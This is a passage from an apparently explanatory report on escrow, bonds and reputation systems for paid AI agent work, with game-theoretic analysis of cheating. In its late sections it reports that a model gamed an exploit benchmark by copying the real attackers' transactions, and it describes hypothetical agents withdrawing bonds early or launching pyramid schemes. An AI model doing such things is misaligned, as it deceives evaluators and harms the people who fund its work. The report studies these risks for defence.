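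Fining silent verifiers may lead them to guess. In the same discussion of the standard by Crapis and colleagues, a developer described a verifier that approved a job despite having too little confidence in its assessment. It could not abstain and would have lost money if the job had expired. A backup verifier would give it a better option.

### Keeping rejected work

The principal still has its copy of the file after a refund, so even an honest rejection can be profitable for it. If the pass mark is 990,000 correct rows and the agent delivers 989,000, the principal gets its money back and can still use almost all of the data.

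To prevent this, the agent could deliver an encrypted file and give the key only to the verifier. The principal would receive the key when the operator was paid, and the verifier would delete its copy of a rejected file. PACT's delivery record can include a download address, but the draft doesn't require encryption. The contract could also let the principal buy a rejected file at a reduced price, which would suit work that is nearly good enough.

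### Where the forfeited money goes

By default, Sharma sends leftover bond money to a neutral account, to discourage principals from inventing failures. For the data transformation, this only reduces the gain from a false failure from 198 USDC to 180, because the principal still gets the price back. It matters more when the bond is large. With the 720 USDC bond that a detection probability of 0.2 would require, the gain would fall from 900 USDC to 180.

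The settlement service chooses the neutral account, which can't belong to a party to the contract. But the service could choose an account run by an associate and would then profit from failures. Destroying the money or having both sides approve the recipient before signing would remove that incentive.

### How large the principal's deposit should be

A deposit that the principal forfeits if its claim fails can make lying unprofitable. Let $G$ be the gain from a successful false claim, $s$ the chance that it succeeds, and $D$ the deposit. A false claim earns nothing on average if $sG$ is no larger than $(1-s)D$, so the deposit must be at least

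$$D \ge \frac{sG}{1-s}$$

If a false claim succeeds 10 per cent of the time and yields 198 USDC, the deposit must be at least 19.8 / 0.9 = 22 USDC to deter it. An honest principal with a 90 per cent chance of winning would lose an average of 2.20 USDC of this deposit, so it would still make its claim. If false claims succeed half the time, the minimum deposit rises to 198 USDC. If the principal is also the verifier, its claims always succeed and no deposit is large enough.

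The deposit also has to rise with the price of the job, but under PACT, a settlement service that requires a deposit publishes a single amount for all challenges. Sharma's example service accepts jobs of up to 50,000 USDC. With a 10 per cent bond, a false claim on the largest job could yield 55,000 USDC if the price were still in escrow. At the same 10 per cent chance of success, deterring that claim would take a deposit of about 6,100 USDC.

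### Damaging a competitor's reputation

Some principals may lie even when they gain nothing from the contract itself. Tomašev and colleagues describe "reputation sabotage", in which a principal hires a competitor's agent for a genuine task and then, to drive the agent out of the market, falsely reports that it failed. If this also wins the principal another contract that yields 5,000 USDC in profit, the total gain is 5,198 USDC and the necessary deposit rises from 22 to about 578 USDC. The settlement service has no information about the other contract.

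Under ERC-8183, an attacker that verifies its own jobs can reject the work, get a full refund and pay only transaction fees. Crapis and colleagues recommend treating a rejection as negative or neutral for the agent's reputation, depending on the reason and on who rejected the work. A reputation service should go further and ignore a principal's rejection unless an independent verifier has signed a failing test result. It could also publish how often each principal rejects work, although an attacker could avoid a bad record by using new identities.

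A principal can also cause failures by setting too short a deadline. In the forum discussion of the standard by Crapis and colleagues, a developer warned that the resulting rejections look like the agent's fault, and suggested that wallets refuse to fund jobs that expire in less than a day.

The first version of PACT allowed an even cheaper attack that didn't require hiring the competitor. The attacker could hire itself for a trivial task, falsely label it a subcontract of the competitor's job, and then fail it. The competitor would lose its bond and get a bad record. Sharma now requires the settlement service to check that whoever commissions a subcontract is the party doing the main job.

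### Deposits from both sides

Some escrow contracts try to do without a verifier by making both sides lose money if the deal fails. One example is "safe remote purchase", from the documentation for Solidity, a programming language for Ethereum smart contracts. Each side deposits twice the price, and the money stays locked until the buyer confirms that the item has arrived. Vyper's *Safe Remote Purchases* is a version in another language and carries a warning that it is only for learning.

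For the 180 USDC job, each side would put in 360 USDC. After confirmation, the principal would get 180 back and the operator would get 540. Suppose the work costs the operator 120 USDC and the file is worth 300 to the principal. The table shows each side's net gain or loss.

| What happens | Operator | Principal |
|---|---|---|
| The agent delivers and the principal confirms | 60 | 120 |
| The agent delivers and the principal never confirms | −480 | −60 |
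| The agent delivers nothing and the principal confirms anyway | 180 | −180 |
| The agent delivers nothing and the principal never confirms | −360 | −360 |

Once the principal has the file, refusing to confirm costs it 180 USDC, so it has a reason to be honest. But its refusal would cost the operator 540 USDC, so the principal can threaten to refuse unless the operator privately pays it 100 USDC. If the operator pays, it loses 40 USDC on the job instead of 480. The threat works only if the operator believes that the principal would sacrifice 180 USDC. A principal with thousands of jobs might carry out a few threats to make the rest believable, or leave the decision to a program that it can't override.

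The operator can make a similar threat by delivering nothing, since the principal loses less by falsely confirming delivery than by leaving the money locked. Correct code doesn't prevent this. *Extracting functional programs from Coq, in Coq* (2021) proves mathematically that an escrow of this kind pays out correctly, but the proof assumes that both parties follow the protocol to the end.

In *Irrationality, Extortion, or Trusted Third-parties*, Goharshady (2021) analyses a version in which both sides report whether the goods arrived, and the contract destroys all the money if they disagree. For the data transformation, the principal would put in 360 USDC, including the price, and the operator would put in 180. After an honest delivery, the principal quickly reports that nothing arrived. If the operator agrees, it gets its 180 USDC back but no pay. If it tells the truth, it loses both its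 pay and the 180. An operator that cares only about money will agree, and the principal gets the file for free.

The usual argument for this design assumes that both sides report at the same time, but on a blockchain one report comes first and the other side can see it. Having both sides submit hashes of their reports doesn't solve the problem, because the cheat wants the victim to know its choice. It can privately send the victim its report and the secret number used in the hash, and the victim can check them against the submitted hash. Goharshady argues that when the blockchain can't observe the delivery, every escrow between two self-interested parties either relies on a third party or lets at least one side extort the other.

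A smart contract can avoid some of these problems if it can check the product itself. *Solving the Buyer and Seller's Dilemma* (Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari, 2018) proposes an escrow for a digital file whose hash the buyer already knows. Both sides put in a deposit, and the seller sends the file in encrypted form. If the buyer complains, it submits the file it received, which the contract decrypts and checks against the hash. The seller loses its deposit if the file is wrong, and the buyer loses its deposit if the complaint is false. If the buyer never responds, the payment and both deposits stay locked.

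The next table uses deposits of 18 USDC from each side and assumes that the agent has delivered the right file.

| What the principal does | Operator | Principal |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the file | 60 | 120 |
| Complains falsely and submits the file | 60 | 102 |
| Submits unreadable data, or never responds | −138 | 102 |

Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari prove that honesty by both sides is the game's only equilibrium in which neither side could gain by changing course at any stage. In this example, every dishonest response costs the principal 18 USDC. But their game doesn't include threats by the principal. The principal could threaten to stay silent, which would cost it 18 USDC and the operator 198, and the operator might pay to prevent that. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari acknowledge that their analysis doesn't cover someone willing to lose money to hurt the other side. A larger deposit from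 the principal would make silence more expensive but would also lock up more money.

The scheme also doesn't suit most delegated work, because nobody can know the hash of a file that the agent hasn't made yet. That work still needs an independent verifier. With a reliable one, the principal only has to deposit enough to deter false claims, such as the 22 USDC calculated above, and the contract doesn't need a penalty that makes both sides lose everything.

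### Cancellation and changed circumstances

An honest principal may find halfway through a job that it no longer needs the work. Under ERC-8183, a principal can cancel freely until it funds the job. After that, only the verifier can reject the job, but a principal that is its own verifier can still do so at any time. If the agent has already used 100 USDC of computation, its operator bears that cost, because the standard doesn't require cancellation pay. PACT has no cancellation step.

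Tomašev and colleagues propose that contracts include compensation for cancellation, but they don't specify how much. Suppose the principal learns halfway through the data transformation that the records are obsolete. The operator has spent 60 USDC and would need another 60 to finish. If the principal pays 120 USDC to cancel, the operator still makes the 60 USDC profit it would have made by finishing, and the principal pays 60 USDC less than the full price. Since the operator could exaggerate its spending, the contract should set cancellation payments in advance and tie them to tested progress, such as 120 USDC once half the rows have passed. It also needs an independent verifier, or the principal could avoid paying by claiming that the work had failed.

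Tomašev and colleagues also want contracts to allow renegotiation after unforeseen outside events. Their examples of changes that can disrupt a job include an outage at a service the agent needs and a sudden rise in the cost of computation. In the earlier example, the operator had to spend another 250 USDC to finish because the data was badly damaged. It would rather forfeit its 18 USDC bond than finish for 180, but it would finish for anything above 232. If the file is worth 300 USDC to the principal, both sides gain from a new price between 232 and 300 USDC.

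An operator could abuse this by inventing a difficulty just before the deadline, when the principal has no time to find anyone else. The contract should therefore name events that the verifier can measure, such as damage to more than 5 per cent of the input rows. It should also pause the deadline during talks, and return the bond if the event is real and the two sides can't agree on a price.

Current protocols make it difficult to change agreed terms. ERC-8183 doesn't allow the price to change once the principal has funded the job. PACT requires a new contract for changed terms, and its draft has no procedure for closing the old one by agreement.

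Informal changes are risky for the operator. If the principal messages the agent to add a column and the agent does so, the file fails the original test, which allows only the agreed columns. Tomašev and colleagues warn that AI agents may be reluctant to challenge a request because they tend to follow instructions and please the user. The operator should therefore tell its agent to treat any requested change as a proposal and keep working to the signed terms until both sides sign new ones.

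## Stopping escape through new identities and subcontractors

An operator that breaks the terms loses its bond even if it changes its name, but a bad record deters it only if it can't easily return under a new one. An operator can also try to pass the penalty to a subcontractor that has nothing to lose.

### When a good reputation makes cheating pay

Gatta and colleagues model the choice between keeping a reputation and sacrificing it for immediate gain. An agent's average score and the depth of its record together determine $v$, the value of the work principals entrust to it each period. An agent gets no work if it has a perfect score but no history, or a long history of terrible scores.

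In each period, the operator either works honestly or cheats. Honest work earns a fee, which is a share $\phi$ of $v$. The operator also has to lock up a stake worth a share $s$ of $v$, and each unit of locked money costs it $a$ per period in lost returns. A cheat takes a larger share $\theta$ of $v$, but it loses the stake, pays a fixed cost $K$ to re-enter the market, and starts again with a poor reputation. Leaving out the cost of effort, the operator's income for the period is

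$$\text{honest: } (\phi - as)\,v \qquad\qquad \text{cheat: } (\theta - s)\,v - K$$

An honest operator also keeps its reputation and can earn the same again. Let $\beta$ be the weight it gives to the next period's income relative to this period's. If reputation changes very slowly, honest work is worth $(\phi - as)v/(1-\beta)$ in total. A growing reputation then makes cheating more tempting when

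$$\theta - s > \frac{\phi - as}{1-\beta}$$

In their simulations, Gatta and colleagues usually set the fee at 6 per cent of the business and the share a cheat can take at 70 per cent. Suppose a period is a week, re-entry costs 500 USDC, there is no stake, and the operator values each week's income 10 per cent less than the previous week's. The table leaves out what a cheat earns after restarting.

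| Business per week | Value of staying honest | Value of cheating once |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 USDC | 600 USDC | 200 USDC |
| 10,000 USDC | 6,000 USDC | 6,500 USDC |

The smaller operator stays honest and the larger one cheats, because the larger one has ten times as much to steal and pays the same to re-enter. The larger operator would also stay honest if it were more patient. If it valued each week's income only 5 per cent less than the previous week's, staying honest would be worth 12,000 USDC to it, more than it would gain by cheating.

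A stake can also keep the less patient operator honest. If the operator stakes 2,000 USDC, which costs 3 per cent a week to lock up, honest work is worth 5,400 USDC and cheating is worth 4,500.

But a stake can make honesty less attractive, because an honest operator pays to keep it locked up every week, while a cheat loses it only once. Without a stake, the patient operator earns 5,500 USDC more by being honest than by cheating. If locked money costs it 5.5 per cent a week, a stake of 2,000 USDC costs it 2,000 if it cheats but 2,200 over time if it stays honest, so the advantage of honesty shrinks to 5,300. For an operator with a lot of business, a stake reduces the advantage of honesty when $a$ is larger than $1-\beta$.

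The larger stake doesn't make cheating profitable here. Gatta and colleagues prove that, when reputation changes very slowly and $a$ is below the fee rate, raising the stake never leads an honest operator to cheat. They leave open what happens if the cost of the stake exceeds the fee. That seems unlikely if the staked money could otherwise earn ordinary returns, since 10 per cent a year is only about 0.2 per cent a week. It is more plausible for an operator that borrows at very high rates to fund its stake.

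A more likely drawback is lower effort. In the model, an honest operator invests less in quality as the stake rises, because a better reputation brings in more business, which ties up more money. Gatta and colleagues recommend a stake no larger than deterrence requires, and suggest paying a return on the locked money.

They also compare an agent that keeps its identity after cheating with one that must restart under a new identity. The forced restart deters an established agent more, because the agent loses the depth of its record as well as its score. If the agent keeps its identity and each new rating counts for a tenth of its score, cheating once lowers a perfect score only from 1 to 0.9. In practice, the operator would choose whichever option suited it better, so a damaged record could never hurt it more than a restart would.

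These results depend on the strong assumptions that ratings match the quality of the work exactly, nobody posts fake ratings, every cheat loses its stake, and no honest operator loses one. Real ratings are much less reliable, and Gatta and colleagues chose their numbers for illustration.

### What the ERC-8004 registries contain

An operator who starts over under a new identity loses less if a convincing new record is easy to build. The ERC-8004 registries give each agent a blockchain token as its identity and let other parties attach ratings to it. The token is transferable, so an operator could instead buy an identity that already has a good record.

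*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every registration and rating on three blockchains, from the launches in January and February 2026 to 13 May 2026. The data include 173,473 registered agents.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
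| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as likely Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The second row is the closest available measure of how many agents are active, about 7 per cent overall. That may be too high, because a file can list a service that doesn't work. On Ethereum, 53 per cent of the identities never linked to a file, and operators registered almost half of the agents in batches of up to 182.

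The ratings have no common scale. Reviewers used the label "review" for both scores out of 5 and scores out of 100, and on Base they entered hundreds of revenue figures in the same field as ratings. A plain average can be meaningless, and it is also easy to manipulate. For ratings that appear to use a 100-point scale, one extra perfect score lifts the median agent's average to 90. Posting that score costs about a quarter of a cent on Base and 5.5 cents on Ethereum.

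Destroying a good record is just as cheap, because the registry accepts enormous negative ratings. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero. The ERC-8004 standard warns against unfiltered averages and relies on other services to decide which reviewers to trust, but Xiong and colleagues found that those services don't exist yet.

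The researchers flagged reviewers as likely Sybil identities when their first funds came from the same wallet. This isn't proof, since a platform might fund wallets for many unrelated users. But the largest groups also moved from agent to agent posting the same scores and labels, and one reviewer on Base rated a single agent 1,181 times. There was little money to protect at the time, as the median agent on Base had received only 70 cents in payments that the researchers could trace to it.

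Later evidence is more limited. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a separate study by Mafrur and Khusumanegara that also found many registrations but little real activity. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026), using data from 3 August 2026, reports 20,922 identities publishing tools through MCP, a protocol that connects AI models to tools, but only 445 active wallets. Those figures cover tool publishers, so they don't show whether the share of active ERC-8004 agents has risen.

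### Faking a good record

An operator can build a good record without fake ratings by taking only jobs that its agent can't fail. Suppose an agent passes 99 jobs worth 1 USDC each and fails one worth 5,000. Its success rate is 99 per cent by number of jobs but 2 per cent by value. Weighting the record by value prevents this, but an expensive job can also be easy, so comparing the agent with others on similar work is more informative. Sharma's PACT includes a hash of the contract in each record, so an operator can show a principal the original contract and prove that it matches the record.

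An operator with two identities can also trade with itself. In the first version of PACT, a record didn't need the settlement service's signature, so the operator could sign a history of successful jobs without moving any money. Sharma now requires the settlement service to sign every record, and argues that faking a history would take the service's private key.

But the operator can get a genuine record without forging anything, by funding a real contract between its own two identities and delivering a trivial file that passes the test. It then gets back the 180 USDC price and the 18 USDC bond, which it can use for the next contract. If each contract takes a day and the money could earn 10 per cent a year elsewhere, 100 fake jobs cost about 5 USDC in lost returns and at most 50 USDC for checking, plus the service's fees.

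Tracing the money can expose some of this. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (2026), a study of payments made through x402, distinguishes real demand from self-payment by checking whether the money reaches anyone outside the payer's own group of wallets. Xiong and colleagues recommend grouping reviewers by their source of funds or a verified identity, and limiting each group's influence. They also recommend making ratings more expensive as their influence grows, for example by requiring a stake that the reviewer can lose. An operator can still hide the connection by funding each wallet through a different route, so a principal should give more weight to records from principals it can identify.

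Operators can also present work they paid for as work they did. In the first version of PACT, a record didn't show who had paid and who had done the work. An operator that had bought 50 data transformations could present those records as 50 completed jobs, or claim another agent's records as its own. In Sharma's second version, each record names the parties and shows whether it is evidence about a buyer or a seller.

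A payment alone is weaker evidence because several ERC-8004 agents can share a wallet, and a payment into that wallet doesn't show which of them earned it. Of 669 ratings on Base that included an x402 payment reference, 668 pointed to payments into the same shared escrow. Xiong and colleagues couldn't trace those payments to particular agents.

An operator may also try to keep failures off its record. Refusing to sign no longer achieves this under PACT, because the settlement service's signature is enough. Under ERC-8004, an operator could pay an unhappy principal to revoke a rating, but the revoked rating would stay visible. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) found no revocations among 980 early ratings.

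PACT still has a gap because an operator can choose which records to show. Sharma advises settlement services not to publish individual contracts without both parties' agreement, since a public list would reveal a firm's suppliers and spending. An operator with 40 successes and 10 failures could therefore present only the successes. A settlement service could prevent this by signing a summary of all the operator's outcomes. Sharma allows services to publish aggregates but doesn't specify such a summary. The summary would also need to include outcomes from other settlement services, or the operator could take its risky jobs elsewhere.

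### Tying identities to an operator

A summary is useful only if it stays with an operator who changes identities. Before accepting a contract, a settlement service could verify the operator's business registration or bank account and link all of the operator's agents to it. A failure by one agent would then appear on the record of every agent the operator runs. The service could do this without publishing the operator's name. PACT doesn't include such a check, because Sharma leaves identity to other systems.

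*Agent-to-Agent Finance* proposes that an agent's identity also include its model or software version, its permitted tasks and its authority over a wallet. The version matters because an operator could earn a good record with an expensive model and then switch to a cheap one under the same name. A dishonest operator could also misreport the version, so the principal would need evidence such as the hardware attestation described earlier.

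An operator could still form a new company after a failure, though this costs more than creating a wallet. A service could also check the company's directors and owners, but these checks make joining slower for everyone. Without them, honest newcomers may be distrusted. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) that when anyone can easily start again, participants have to treat all newcomers with suspicion.

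If an agent has no reliable record, the principal can start it on small jobs and require a bond large enough to deter cheating by itself. The principal should also cap how much it entrusts to any agent on the basis of a score. *AgentValve* (2026) warns that a buying agent that bases payment decisions directly on a public score may risk an arbitrarily large amount, because the reputation system sets no limit.

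### Who pays when a subcontractor fails

An operator can also use subcontracting to put a disposable identity between itself and a loss. Suppose A pays B 180 USDC for a file, and B hires C to do the work. B's contract with C caps the amount that the settlement service may take from C's side at 60 USDC. B's contract with A has a cap of 180 USDC, and B has posted a bond of the same size.

If B could pass its liability to C, it could set up C as a new identity with almost no money. When C failed, B would tell A to claim from C. A's maximum claim would fall from 180 USDC to 60, and if C had posted a bond of only 6 USDC, A would recover 6. B would keep its own bond and a clean record, and its operator would discard C.

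Under Sharma's rules, B still owes A the full remedy, because A chose B and has no contract with C. C's bond compensates B, because B is C's customer, and the settlement service can't reduce A's claim or make A wait for C to pay. Owing the full remedy also gives B a reason to choose C carefully and check its work.

This can leave an honest B with a large loss. If C is independent and has a bond of 60 USDC, B pays A 180 and recovers 60, so it loses 120. Sharma's example has a second subcontractor, D, with another cap of 60. If both fail, B can recover at most 120 and loses at least 60. Sharma advises B to make the caps add up to its own exposure but lets it accept the risk of a shortfall. A high cap doesn't help B if the subcontractor's bond is small, so B should check the bonds too.

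The same is true for A. Under the rule against passing liability down the chain, B owes A the full remedy, but the settlement service can collect only what B has deposited, which is 18 USDC in Sharma's example contract. An operator could also skip the subcontractor and use a disposable identity with few assets as B.

### Attaching a failed job to a rival's contract

Linking contracts also enabled the attack on a competitor described earlier, in which an outsider fails a job it gave itself and the failure counts against B's contract. The attack worked because the first version of PACT recorded the main contract only as text, which the settlement service didn't check.

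In the second version, the subcontract must include the identifier and hash of the main contract. The settlement service finds the main contract, checks the hash, and confirms that the buyer in the subcontract is the seller in the main contract. The attacker would therefore need B's signature. The service must reject the subcontract if it can't find the main contract, which could make it hard to split a chain between settlement services. It must also reject circular chains, and by default it allows a maximum depth of eight.

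### Why subcontracts must settle first

B's contract can't become final, and its bond stays locked, until C's contract is final. Otherwise, B could withdraw its bond while C's work was still in dispute. B's final record must also contain a hash of the records of all its linked subcontracts, which prevents anyone from removing a failed one later. The settlement service can't compute that hash until those records exist.

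The first version of PACT required the same hash but compared only the deadlines for the work. If C's challenge window closed after B's, B's contract was due to become final before C's record existed, so the settlement service couldn't follow its own rules. The second version accepts a subcontract only if

$$D_C + W_C + T_C < D_B + W_B$$

Here $D$ is the deadline for each job, $W$ is the length of its challenge window, and $T_C$ is the longest time allowed for a dispute over C's work. With one-hour windows and disputes of up to a day, C's deadline must be more than 24 hours before B's. In a chain of eight contracts with these settings, the last job would be due more than a week before the first. A two-day data transformation has time for only one level of subcontracting.

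This rule doesn't fully protect A if the work finishes early. Suppose C's part passes its test at 8:30 and B delivers the whole file, which passes at 9:00. Someone challenges C's part at 9:20, and the dispute lasts until the next day, but A's window for claims closes at 10:00. If C's part turns out to be faulty, B can recover money from C, but A can no longer make a claim, even though B's bond is still locked. Keeping A's window open until all the subcontracts are final would fix this.

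The formula also leaves out the time a verifier takes to report. PACT sets no deadline for this, so B's bond could stay locked indefinitely if the verifier on C's job never reports. The backup verifier suggested earlier would therefore protect B as well as C.

These delays give B a reason to hire C without linking the contracts. B would still owe A the full remedy, but A wouldn't know that C had worked on the file, and C's failures wouldn't appear in B's record. If the file contains customer data, A may need to know who handled it. The main contract should require B to disclose its subcontractors and penalize nondisclosure even if the file passes its test. A settlement service can't detect an undisclosed subcontractor by itself, so enforcing this term would require evidence such as access logs.

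## Correcting wrong penalties

A settlement service can wrongly take an operator's bond even when nobody cheats. A bug in the smart contract may move money in a way neither side agreed to. The verifier may report a failure that never happened, so correct code acts on false data. Or the code and the verdict may both be correct but the agreed term unfair, as when a contract takes the whole bond because a file arrived a minute late.

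Programmers can repair a flaw, a reviewer can overrule a false verdict, and a court can refuse to uphold an unfair term, but all of these are harder once the money has been transferred.

### What AI agents can find in contract code

A flaw in a smart contract is worth money to whoever finds it first, because the contract holds the funds and its code is usually public. In a study that Anthropic published in December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues measured how well language models find such flaws. They collected 405 contracts that attackers had robbed between 2020 and 2025, then had ten models attack simulated copies. For 207 of the contracts, at least one model succeeded within eight attempts of up to an hour each. The models' training data might have included accounts of some of those attacks, so a stricter test used only contracts robbed after a model's training data ended. In that test,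 Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against 13 of 20 contracts.

The researchers then looked for new flaws in 2,849 recent contracts that had no known ones. In simulation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each found two, together worth 3,694 dollars. Running GPT-5 on every contract, with no hint of where to look, cost 3,476 dollars, or 1.22 dollars per contract, so an attacker would have made only 218 dollars before labor costs. Four days after the agent found one of the flaws, a real attacker used it to take about 1,000 dollars.

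Later tests give conflicting results on how far this ability extends. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes a test built from past audit findings, and The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* gives its launch figures for finding flaws. In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) added 22 real attacks from after the release of every model they tested. In *CyberChainBench*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used 541 real attacks, 200 of them for the exploitation test.

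| Test | Material | Best score for finding flaws | Best score for exploiting them |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVMbench, February 2026 | 117 flaws from 40 audits | 45.6% | 71.0% |
| Peng and colleagues, March 2026 | 22 new attacks | 65% | No success in 110 attempts |
| CyberChainBench, June 2026 | 541 past attacks | 37.5% | 43.7% of the original attackers' profit, on average |

Different amounts of help probably explain much of the disagreement. In CyberChainBench's exploitation test, the agents already knew which function was flawed and the type of flaw. The agents that Peng and colleagues tested had no such hints and had to work with the real state of a blockchain. EVMbench used a blank local blockchain, and its flaws were public.

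Agents can cheat on these tests too. In *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?*, researchers at the venture capital firm a16z crypto tested GPT-5.4 on 20 past price-manipulation attacks. It appeared to reproduce 10, but it had used a source-code lookup service to find the real attackers' transactions and copy them. According to MPost's *When AI Agent Finds The Bug But Can’t Break The System*, it reproduced only 2 of the 20 after the researchers blocked access to those transactions. With instructions based on the same 20 attacks, it reproduced 70 per cent.

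### Why escrow contracts attract attacks

The amount an attacker can take depends mainly on how much money a contract holds. Xiao and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between the amount taken and the complexity of the code. One data transformation job locks up only 198.50 USDC, but an ERC-8183 contract can hold many jobs at once, and 10,000 jobs of that size would lock up almost 2 million USDC.

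Giving each job a separate contract helps less if every contract runs the same code, because an attacker can reuse one flaw against all of them. In one case in the Anthropic study, GPT-5 took 1.12 million dollars in simulated funds, while Opus 4.5 took 3.5 million by attacking many other targets with the same flaw. Even a single small escrow may be worth attacking. In CyberChainBench, an exploitation attempt with GPT-5.5 cost 2.39 dollars, so attacking an escrow of 198.50 USDC would be profitable on average if more than 1.2 per cent of attempts succeeded.

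The code that handles the bond may be the weakest part, because under ERC-8183 it is an add-on that fewer people will use and examine than the core.

A party to the job may also try to attack the contract. An agent that can deposit a bond already has a wallet and the tools to call the contract. Marino and Juels (2026) warn in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm* that smart contracts could become a frequent target of specification gaming, since money is a shortcut to so many goals. An agent told to avoid losing the bond might look for a way to withdraw it early instead of finishing the work. The benchmarks don't show how likely this is, because the researchers told the agents to attack.

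Hiding the code is a poor defence. *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* (2026) explains that published source code gives attackers' models something to analyse, and that restrictions on models don't help when attackers run their own. But attackers robbed 116 of the 541 contracts in CyberChainBench even though those 116 had no published source. An honest operator also needs to read the code before trusting it with a bond.

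### Limiting what a flaw can cost

The developer should run AI agents on the contract before anyone deposits money, since a scan costs little. Peng and colleagues found that agents reliably catch familiar mistakes, such as a missing check on who may call a function. But the best configuration found only 47.5 per cent of the flaws in the EVMbench test set, so a clean scan is weak evidence that the code is safe. Peng and colleagues recommend using agents for a first pass and people for checks that depend on understanding the particular protocol. Human audits also miss flaws. The exchange Balancer lost more than 120 million dollars to a rounding error in November 2025, although several firms had audited its code.

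Formal verification goes further by proving mathematically that a program has a stated property for every possible input. For an escrow, one useful property is that the contract always holds enough money to settle every open job. If job $i$ has an unreleased price $E_i$, a bond $B_i$ and a verification fund $V_i$, the contract's balance must satisfy

$$\text{balance} \ge \sum_i (E_i + B_i + V_i)$$

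Withdrawing the same bond twice would violate this condition. The contract can also check the condition at the end of every transaction and cancel any transaction that breaks it. Neither method would catch a rule that sends the right amount to the wrong person, unless the developer has also specified who should receive it. A proof also can't show that a verdict is true or that a term is fair.

A limit on withdrawals reduces the damage from flaws that remain. If the 10,000 jobs each take two days and finish at an even rate, about 41,000 USDC leaves the contract each hour. A limit of 100,000 USDC an hour would leave room for ordinary payments and stop a thief from taking all 2 million at once. But a burst of honest payments may have to wait, and an attacker could cause such a delay by finishing many of its own jobs together.

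The contract could also delay every payment by 24 hours. At a return of 10 per cent a year, this would cost the recipient of 198 USDC about five cents. The delay is useful only if someone watches the pending payments and can stop a bad one, which requires giving that person some power over the contract.

### Who may stop or change the contract

Marino and Juels argue that cryptocurrency creates new kinds of harm because nobody may be able to stop a blockchain transaction, even after spotting the harm. With ordinary money, a bank can refuse a transfer or freeze an account, and a government can order it to do so. In their example, an AI agent meant to increase its holdings launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. The scheme could keep attracting victims, with no practical way to shut it down. They attribute these new harms to autonomy, anonymity and automaticity, and want researchers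 to study kill switches for smart contracts, among other safeguards.

The claim that nobody can freeze accounts or change contracts is overstated. Circle, the company that issues USDC, can block an address from moving its tokens. Of the 541 attacked contracts in CyberChainBench, 153 used a design that lets someone replace the code. Ethereum's users have also reversed a theft once, in 2016. After a thief took about 50 million dollars' worth of Ethereum's currency from an investment fund called The DAO, most users adopted new software that returned the money, while a minority kept the original chain running. A small operator can't expect a rescue like that, so the contract's designer has to decide beforehand who can intervene.

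The simplest power is a pause key, which lets its holder stop all payments. A pause usually comes too late to stop a theft, because an attacker can often take everything in one transaction. Combined with a 24-hour delay, a pause could save all the money.

The holder can also misuse the key. Under ERC-8183, anyone can trigger a refund to the principal after a job's deadline. If a pause blocks the verifier's approval but doesn't stop the deadline from running, a holder who favours the principal can pause the contract until the job expires, and the principal can then get a refund for good work. Every deadline should therefore be extended by the length of the pause. The pause should also end automatically after, say, three days, so that the holder can't demand a ransom for lifting it.

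Article 36 of the EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, similarly requires a safe way to stop or interrupt smart contracts that carry out data-sharing agreements. A contract that pays an agent to convert records is mainly a contract for services, so it would probably fall outside the article unless it also controlled access to the data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed deleting the article, so anyone relying on it should check whether that has become law.

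A pause stops the loss but doesn't fix the flaw. With upgradeable code, users call a contract at a fixed address, which passes each call to a separate program that an authorised person can replace to fix the flaw. Such repairs can easily do damage. In CyberChainBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro's patches blocked the original attack in 98.9 per cent of cases, but only 1.1 per cent also left all the sampled ordinary transactions working. GPT-5.5 achieved both in 23.4 per cent of cases.

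Anyone who can replace the code can install a program that sends every bond to their own account. Requiring several people to approve a change helps, unless one deception can fool them all. In February 2025, thieves took about 1.5 billion dollars from the exchange Bybit by tampering with the web page on which its staff approved transactions. Several people signed what looked like a routine transfer but in fact replaced the wallet's code.

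A penalty contract is safer if new code applies only to new jobs and an existing job moves to it only when both parties sign. If someone finds a flaw in the old code, the pause protects open jobs while the parties decide. This is slower than giving one administrator full control, but the operator can be sure that nobody will rewrite the penalty without its consent after it deposits the bond.

### Overruling a false verdict

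Even a program that runs correctly pays the wrong person if the verdict is false, and under ERC-8183 that outcome is final. For some jobs, a contract can repeat the calculation itself instead of relying on a report. *SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure* (2026) describes verifier contracts that do this when the job is to compute the hash of a document. Its tests on a local blockchain include wrong approvals, wrong rejections and silence. A blockchain can repeat a calculation this small, but using it to look up and compare thousands of customer records would cost too much.

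The same work notes that the basic ERC-8183 escrow still accepts an approval after the deadline if nobody has triggered the refund, so an honest verifier that is late can still get the operator paid. A principal that is owed a refund should collect it quickly, before a late approval can release the money to the operator.

A verdict can also be accurate and still blame the wrong party. If the server holding the finished file goes offline, a verifier may truthfully report that it couldn't open the file, even though the agent did the work. The proposer of *ERC-8210*, a draft standard for collateral that covers agents' failures, acknowledges that blockchain data often can't distinguish an agent's fault from an infrastructure failure. Under the draft, anyone can trigger the payment once a claim is approved. A contract that uses this rule should add a delay between approval and payment, so that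 the operator has time to produce evidence such as the server's logs.

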